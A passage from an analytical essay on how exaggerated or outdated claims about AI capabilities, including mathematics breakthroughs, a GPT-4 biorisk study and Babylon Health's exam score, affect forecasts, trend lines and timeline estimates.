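This doesn't mean that half the literature understates AI. The two researchers caution that a finding from an older model is not necessarily wrong, and they didn't rerun any of the experiments on newer models. They had also expected papers with negative findings to use older models than papers with positive ones, but found no sign of this. The models in negative papers were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with an interval between 0.79 points closer and 0.20 points further away.

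Still, the same lag makes negative findings less reliable than positive ones. Today's best model would very probably pass a test that a two-year-old model passed, but it might pass or fail one that the older model failed. A literature full of both kinds of outdated result will therefore probably make AI look less capable than it is.

Bowman's essay on underclaiming describes how researchers kept citing a 2017 study in which adding one irrelevant sentence to a text fooled programs that answered questions about it, even after newer programs had become much harder to fool. Bowman argued that this habit makes it harder to prepare for more powerful AI, because people who think the systems barely work have little reason to plan for more capable ones.

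### A biological-risk result that vanished

Companies usually want their models to look capable, but they don't want them to look capable of helping people make weapons. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI tested whether it helped people with five stages of creating a biological weapon, from coming up with an idea to releasing the agent. According to Chan, students did better with GPT-4 on three of the stages and experts did better on all five, and these improvements were statistically significant when added together, although OpenAI reported that they were not.

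The difference came from a correction for multiple tests. Someone who runs five tests has five chances of a false alarm, so statisticians often require stronger evidence from each test, such as a p-value below 0.01 instead of 0.05. Chan objects that OpenAI was asking one question, whether the model helps with the whole job, and that the five stages were parts of the answer.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose GPT-4 improves performance at each of five stages by 1.5 standard errors. None of the five results is significant, with or without the correction. But if the errors are independent, the total improvement is 5 × 1.5 / √5 ≈ 3.4 standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand experiments. If the same people did every stage, the errors would probably be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the total improvement is about 2.3 standard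 errors, which is still significant.

OpenAI's correction would have been reasonable for finding out which stage GPT-4 helps with, but Chan's method is better for deciding whether the model adds to the danger. Chan also goes a little too far, though, in concluding that GPT-4 makes it easier for people with some expertise to develop bioweapons, since the participants only did test tasks. A reader who saw only OpenAI's "no significant effect" could easily have taken it to mean no effect, which neither analysis supports.

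### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their unreleased models had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In a sceptical article for Scientific American, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl pointed out that AI systems often generate several solutions and submit the best. A model with a 40% chance of solving a problem has a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, though it still has to select the correct solution.

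Riehl had other reasons for doubt. The Olympiad's president said the organisation couldn't validate the companies' methods or rule out human involvement. Five models already on the market, including OpenAI's o3, had produced no complete solutions in a parallel contest. Olympiad problems take hours, while research problems can take years, and chatbots made subtle mistakes when Riehl asked them about current research. Riehl wanted proofs that a computer could check, and wrote that "we aren't quite there, yet".

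Nearly all of this criticism was fair to the models of 2025, but it did not predict the next year well. The mathematician Daniel Litt later told Epoch AI that basically every frontier model had reached gold standard on the latest Olympiad. OpenAI's false claim about ten Erdős problems in October 2025 gave sceptics another reason for doubt, but in May 2026 the company disproved the unit distance conjecture.

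The doubts now shifted from whether AI could do research to how much the result meant. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggested that experts would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent time looking, but most believed the conjecture was true. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that nobody knew how many problems OpenAI had tried without success: "we have a numerator but not a denominator."

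In July, an AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about equations built from polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said this was exactly what one would expect AI to be able to do, and made the reasonable point that one counterexample is a different kind of achievement from a proof (The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, its next major model, had solved ten more open problems, using roughly $2,000 of computing at an existing model's prices. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, recalled that people used to gloat about how bad language models were at mathematics.

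### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for solving each one.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treated as continuous matter rather than as molecules. The problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Proving any one of four statements, labeled A to D, would settle the official version. Under A and B the fluid stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down.

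OpenAI's system proved statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest until a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inwards and stretches out, and its core shrinks as it speeds up, so the total energy stays finite. Several terms in the equations become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance them remains smooth.

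The hard part was keeping the force smooth. The Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to build a blow-up by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but their method required a force too rough to meet the official conditions. The OpenAI proof relies heavily on their work, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

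OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on different versions of the problem. About 100 agents first proved blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, when no force acts on the fluid. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. OpenAI disclosed these details, including that people chose the problem and steered the search, so the work scores 2 (supervised) rather than 3 on the autonomy scale.

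GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass, so people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the official problem.

#### A few hours without a proof

OpenAI first described the result on a call with reporters. That evening, Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that outsiders had nothing to check, whereas two mathematicians working on related problems had already released Lean files. Less than four hours later, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's full statement in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The statement came with the paper and the Lean proof.

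During those hours, readers were right to reserve judgement, but they would have been wrong to assume that no proof existed. Some doubts continued after the proof was published. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a blow-up with an applied force met the prize conditions, and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the $1 million as a sign that the company had doubts too. But the official problem allows a smooth force, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the institute's description of it, told Quanta Magazine, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved." OpenAI had just spent millions of dollars on computing and may not have cared about the prize.

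#### The dispute over credit

The two mathematicians were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent most of a year on the problem with the help of Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. By 22 August they had a proof, checked in Lean, of blow-up for the Euler equations with a force. Just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster published their results early and alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then adopted the same method.

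OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and realised only later whom the rumour was about. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Euler proof used a quite different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one. Both teams were building on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which offers an innocent explanation for the similarity.

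The harder question is about training data. In the statement Willison quotes, Buckmaster recalls asking whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts, and getting no answer about training. OpenAI's statement says that nobody looked up their data and that de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, though it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

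According to Willison, OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write the paper about its result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority for the Euler equations with a force. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Axios asked whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools for unpublished work. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle that question, and outsiders can't inspect how OpenAI trained the model.

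#### What mathematicians learned

Two weeks later, few mathematicians doubted the proof, but many said it had taught them little. AI wrote the 166-page paper. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones, but thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. James Maynard of Oxford had also found it very hard to gain any understanding from the paper.

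The headline's "nothing" is too strong. Córdoba says that ten years ago nobody believed the equations could blow up, and mathematicians now know that they can. They lack a clear account of why, which might help them understand turbulence. Haste seems to have made this worse. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers he and Alpöge had rushed out, calling it "AI slop".

Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement criticising the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group to help review and share new results, though the group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

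People who argue about whether the announcement was hype are often arguing about different questions.

| Question | Evidence | Answer by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the proof correct? | Lean check, experts' comments | Yes |
| Is the result new? | No earlier proof; earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | Yes, though the method builds on theirs |
| Who deserves the credit? | Conflicting statements, private training data | Disputed |
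| Did it bring insight? | Mathematicians' reports | Very little so far |

A critic can be right about the last two rows without giving any reason to doubt the first two. The first two matter most for estimating what AI can do, though a mathematician who wants to understand fluids may care most about the last.

### The denominator arrives

In October OpenAI published the kind of figure Marcus had asked for. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and special cases of another 27%. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried, far below the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement.

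Mathematicians had fully solved none of these problems, so 6% is better than it may sound. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, less than 5% of the total.

The complaint that mathematicians had learned little didn't apply to every result. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer said he found one of his own favourite techniques in the AI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction".

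On 20 November Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Less than two weeks later, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The ranking measures how often papers mention a problem, not how difficult it is, and people with heavy AI assistance found some of the solutions.

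Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the previous decade. In OpenAI's October release, the share was 21%. These figures are some evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

### What to conclude from a debunked claim

Learning that a company exaggerated should usually lower a reader's confidence in the capability only a little. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a claimed capability is real, and that companies exaggerate 40% of their announcements about real capabilities and 60% of those about capabilities that aren't real. These numbers are invented, but they allow for companies exaggerating more when they have less to report. If the reader learns that the announcement was exaggerated, the chance that the capability is real falls to 0.4 / (0.4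 + 0.6) = 40%.

A good re-evaluation is much stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability. If testers would detect a real capability 90% of the time and wrongly report one the model lacks 10% of the time, a negative result would cut the chance that the model has it from 50% to 10%. But that applies only to the model they tested. In the summer of 2025, five leading public models couldn't produce one complete solution to an Olympiad problem, but anyone who repeated this in September 2026 as a fact about AI would have been badly out of date.

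Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a clear target and leaves sceptics little room to argue. Progress there doesn't mean that every capability people dismiss will soon arrive. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus quotes, warned against generalising from mathematics and coding to other uses of AI. Mathematics is also a hand-picked example, and the sceptics of 2015 were right about self-driving cars for years.

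## How do inflated announcements affect forecasts?

Forecasters use AI announcements in three ways. They may take one as proof that an event they were forecasting has happened, add its score to a trend line, or revise their view of how fast AI is improving. Exaggeration can cause errors in all three, but forecasters underestimated AI in most of the forecasts checked in recent years.

### Settling a question

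Forecasting tournaments and websites write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. If a company's own statement counts as proof under those rules, an overclaim can settle a question wrongly. Suppose a tournament had asked in September 2025 whether AI would solve an open Erdős problem by the end of the year, and had accepted public statements by leading laboratories as proof. Kevin Weil's post about GPT-5 would have settled the question as a yes, and forecasters who had correctly said no would have lost points.

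The wording of the rules for grading a forecast matters even when nobody exaggerates. In July 2025 unreleased models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the public models that others tested did not. That summer, the answer to "Will an AI reach the gold-medal standard?" was therefore yes, while the answer to "Will an AI that anyone can use reach it?" was no. The answer would also have been no under a rule requiring the organisers to validate the companies' methods. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counts the Olympiad prediction as correct because Google's model scored 35 points out of 42.

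### Changing a forecaster's mind

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change a forecaster's probability that a milestone is real. The forecaster converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies them by how many times likelier the evidence would be if the milestone were real than if it were not, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has reached some milestone, which is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. A careful company would announce the milestone 90% of the time if it had reached it and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so an announcement is nine times as likely if the milestone is real. The announcement raises the odds to 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the probability to 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%. A boastful company would also announce a real milestone 90% of the time, but would announce one it hadn't reached 30%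 of the time. Its announcement is only three times as likely if the milestone is real, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the probability to 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%.

In this example, a forecaster who mistakes the boastful company for the careful one ends up 26 percentage points too high. One who ignores the boastful company altogether stays at 20%, which is 23 points too low, an error almost as large.

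News coverage makes it easy to count the same evidence several times. If ten newspapers report the boastful company's claim from one press release, their stories add no evidence beyond the release, because they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. A forecaster who has already allowed for the release should stay at 43%. Multiplying the odds by three for each story would instead multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and turn a 20% chance into near certainty. A reporter who calls an outside expert does add evidence, as does an independent re-evaluation. If a positive result is nine times as likely when the capability is real as when it isn't, it raises the odds from 0.75 to 6.75 and the probability to 87%.

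Some forecasters openly give weight to what people at AI companies say. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for moving the group's forecasts earlier, including that company researchers it respects kept saying AI would soon automate AI research. The group didn't put much weight on this, since many other researchers expect a longer wait. But it reasoned that if nobody at the companies had thought they could automate coding by 2029, that would have been good evidence against it, so the fact that some do must count a little in favour. This reasoning is sound as long as forecasters remember that people at AI companies have reasons to be optimistic whether or not they are right.

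#### Looking for the effect of a single announcement

Metaculus, a website where people post and revise probability forecasts, keeps a dated history of the forecasts on its questions. Researchers could use these histories to test whether a disputed announcement moved forecasts and whether a correction moved them back. Good cases include GPT-4's bar exam percentile in March 2023, OpenAI's FrontierMath score for o3 in December 2024 and the Erdős posts of October 2025.

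For each case, researchers would record the forecast just before the announcement, a few days after it and again after the correction. They would also need comparison questions unaffected by the announcement, because forecasts drift for other reasons. A jump followed by a fall would suggest that the claim had temporarily misled forecasters. If the forecast never jumped, they had probably already discounted the claim. A jump with no fall would be ambiguous, since forecasters might have missed the correction or decided that the capability was real anyway. The o3 case is especially hard to interpret, because Epoch AI's lower score came from a different version of the model and didn't refute the higher one.

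The surveys and published updates described below can't settle how inflated announcements affect forecasts. Months pass between rounds, and the Erdős posts lasted only days, so the effect of any one announcement is mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened.

### Adding a point to a trend line

Exaggeration affects trend lines more predictably. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release.

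Suppose the best model's true score is 162, the true trend is 14 points a year, and a forecaster wants to know when the index will reach 190. The correct answer is in two years, because (190 − 162) / 14 = 2. If every score is 3.5 points too high, the forecaster starts from 165.5 and predicts 24.5 / 14 = 1.75 years, which is three months too early. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the slope, so the forecast is three months early for any other target too.

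Inflation that grows over time distorts a forecast more than constant inflation does. If scores were accurate two years ago and have gradually become 3.5 points too high, the measured slope is 15.75 points a year instead of 14. A forecast based on those scores starts too high and rises too fast, so its error grows with the distance to the target.

| Inflation of the scores | Measured slope | Predicted time to 190 | Predicted time to 232 |
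|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 a year | 24 months | 60 months |
| Always 3.5 points | 14 a year | 21 months | 57 months |
| From 0 to 3.5 points over two years | 15.75 a year | 19 months | 51 months |

One exaggerated score can't much change a forecast that is fitted to many others. Adding 3.5 points to the score of Claude Fable 5, the last of Epoch AI's 13 models, would steepen the fitted line by about 0.8 points a year and make it reach 190 about two months sooner.

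These errors are modest compared with ordinary uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so even an uninflated score could easily be three points off. Its 90% interval for the next record model on 1 January 2027 is ten points wide, which is more than eight months of progress. Inflation doesn't cancel out over many models as random errors tend to, but the earlier comparison of developers' scores with Epoch AI's own gives little reason to expect a large bias.

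An index of many benchmarks also tempers excitement about any single one. Some of GPT-6 Astra's launch scores were nearly perfect, but its index score of 166 was less than a point above the trend line.

Growing inflation steepens the trend line, so it could be mistaken for a real acceleration. Tests that developers have less reason to prepare for offer one way to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examines the change in 2024. Three of its four measures, including the index, sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but results on the fourth, WeirdML V2, fitted a single straight line. WeirdML V2 is a programming test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hadn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, models really improved at the tasks developers trained them for, and a forecaster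 who assumed the same speed-up everywhere would have been wrong even if every score was accurate.

### Have forecasts been too early?

People who worry about hype usually assume that it leads forecasters to expect milestones too early. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome on four questions about AI.

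| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected much slower progress. They were too optimistic about green energy, however, so general pessimism about technology doesn't fully explain their error. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

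With only four questions, one resolution can change the averages substantially. If the Olympiad question had resolved as no, perhaps because the rules required a model that anyone could use, the superforecasters' average would have been 34% instead of 9.7%, and the experts' 45% instead of 24.6%. Both groups would still have been too pessimistic about the three benchmarks.

The experts probably heard more of the AI companies' claims than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less wrong. But they also knew more about AI, so this doesn't show that hype helped them. The tournament also doesn't show that hype had no effect. Hype may have led everyone to predict earlier dates that were still too late, which would have made their forecasts more accurate. To separate the effect of hype from that of technical knowledge, researchers would need forecasters who had seen the same technical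 evidence without the publicity.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple program that assumed current trends would continue. This somewhat supports relying on trend lines, although the program did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

#### The expert panel and the Millennium problem

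The institute later set up a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it surveys repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. OpenAI's system proved the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026.

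An event happening doesn't make a 60% forecast of it wrong. But if the experts' 60% covered 15 years at a constant yearly rate, they gave the first year only about a 6% chance. They may have given it even less if they expected most of the progress to come later.

Murphy and colleagues note that nearly all of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was close, so the experts were not repeating what the companies told them. About half of the total variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, so the median does not show how widely their opinions ranged.

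Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and also found that most had been too conservative. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd's own forecasts had also been too slow, even though many readers had accused the article containing them of uncritically accepting company hype. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and Todd thinks only slightly, since a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well.

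That still means taking up to three times as long as promised, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to hire this year. Dismissing the prediction would be a much larger error, though.

#### Forecasts that did come too early

AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks famous predictions, had settled five of its 11 by early September 2026, and only the one about the Olympiad had come true. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and join the workforce as agents that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't typical of AI forecasts. It also grades them against deadlines, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Its results are therefore compatible with Todd's more favorable assessment of the same executives.

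*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own group's work and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% as more data came in. At 65% of the pace, an event predicted to be 20 months away would take about 31 months, and at 75%, about 27.

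Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a higher score on one benchmark than any model achieved. The error may mean little, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models Epoch AI had tested. Forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores than those who expected it later, so a survey's result depends partly on who answers it.

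Surveys with different participants are also hard to compare over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that AI researchers' median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from real progress or were repeating an old habit of placing the date 15 to 25 years away. The 2023 median fits that habit because it was 24 years away, but researchers answered the earlier survey in 2016, when 2061 was 45 years away. Asking the same people again allows a better comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time the institute's expert panel revisited a question it had answered in the summer of 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

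#### When the forecasters exaggerate

Announcements by forecasting organisations can also fail to match their own evidence. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the expert panel, objected to how it described one of the questions. The question asked for a "metaprediction", a forecast of what other people would later judge. The institute corrected both the post and the report.

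The institute also asked superforecasters when AI would match them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's February 2026 summary left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a stake in the answer.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July the institute found AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters, meaning it found no statistically significant difference between them. Parity in this sense is a weaker claim than equality, as it was for Microsoft's translations. But de Neufville, a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. De Neufville has since been working with a company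 that makes AI forecasters.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because progress on coding tasks was faster than they had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates that were only slightly earlier.

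On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts sharply earlier. They all now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

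The biggest reason was a report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. Under their most aggressive model in August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

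METR's estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. The same conversion turns that range into an AI contribution of between 1.2 and 2.4 times, and the low end would be much less startling. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

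The group also tried several other methods, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These methods share some of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. One extends Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI had automated, and another adjusts the group's main model to match METR's estimate for Anthropic. A mistake in Anthropic's data could therefore affect several results at once.

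#### Did Anthropic's progress really speed up?

Some readers accept that Anthropic sped up but doubt the explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, compares each company's best scores on the public index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because the two companies took turns in the lead, the field as a whole didn't double its speed twice.

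nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations had the same cause: large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Nobody attributed OpenAI's 2024 acceleration to help from coding agents, because those agents weren't good enough yet. If Anthropic simply made the same change later, forecasters shouldn't expect AI's help to keep pushing the speed up. This is a good reason for caution about the 80%, though two companies could speed up by similar amounts for different reasons.

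dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, including one without any trend lines. A jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. METR had permission to share almost none of the relevant data, so outsiders can redraw the chart but can't do the analysis again.

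### What OpenAI's loss figures can show

Later that month, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the company's figures for pretraining loss. This loss, measured before any further training, shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is low when the model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands.

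*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's tests of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. It fits two straight lines to the losses, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity (roughly the number of options the model is choosing between at each step) fell by 2% a year before that date and by 14% a year after it.

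A forecaster who extends the steeper trend line will expect very rapid progress, so it matters whether the change in slope will last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests a simpler explanation, which is that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work and using computing power it already had. The company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once.

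From late 2022 to November 2026, the two lines together imply a total fall of about 0.19, or an average of a little under 0.05 a year. That is twice the old rate, not seven times. This average is a better guide to next year than the steep line if gw is right, but it is much too low if AI is now finding improvements that people would have missed.

Other doubts concern the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI hadn't corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which affects the score. That change came with GPT-4o, so it alone wouldn't explain the bend in the curve two years later. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The blog's author doubts this but notes that OpenAI says the test sample was small.

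Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, while the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 126 to 153. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who looked only at loss at the end of 2025 would have thought that OpenAI was barely making progress. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) had already avoided perplexity as a measure because it misses the gains from reasoning models.

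On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's curve is useful background, but it isn't a re-evaluation of OpenAI's result, because each company measured its own models.

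It isn't obvious whether a company would want to overstate or understate its AI progress. Reports of fast progress impress investors and recruits, but they may also alarm regulators and give rivals useful information. Forecasters therefore can't correct for self-interest just by lowering the reported figures.

Forecasters can look for evidence that doesn't depend on a company's permission. In August 2026 METR published a study that searched public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity for signs that language models had raised the rate of discovery. An earlier note examined who was responsible for improvements in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contests and public records may miss what happens inside a laboratory, but anyone can recheck the data.

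## How do inflated announcements affect policy and markets?

Officials and investors often act on an AI announcement within days, long before anyone can re-evaluate the claim. To judge how much an inflated claim mattered, we need to know whether the people who acted cited it and what they would probably have done without it. Both are hard to establish because officials and investors seldom explain their reasons in detail. In the cases below, the claims seem to have affected when people acted more than what they eventually did.

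### Babylon and the doctors' exam

In June 2018 the British company Babylon Health, which offered medical consultations through an app, announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions from the final exam for trainee general practitioners. Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors* and HTN printed almost the same text, describing the AI as able to give health advice "on-par with practising clinicians". The questions came from the Royal College of General Practitioners' public samples and from exam-preparation publishers.

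According to Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (2018), the company compared its AI's score of 81% with an average pass mark of 72%. A pass mark is the lowest score a trainee needs to pass, so beating it doesn't show that the AI did better than a typical candidate, let alone an experienced doctor.

Babylon also compared its system with seven doctors. AI Business' *Doctors In Uproar As Babylon Claim AI Bot Outperforms GPs* (2018) gives the system's accuracy as 80%, within the doctors' range of 64% to 94%. In the company's own paper, *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018), the system listed the correct condition among its top three suggestions in 13 of 15 exam-style cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96%. The scoring is also lenient, since an exam candidate who must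 choose one answer gets no credit for having the right one in third place.

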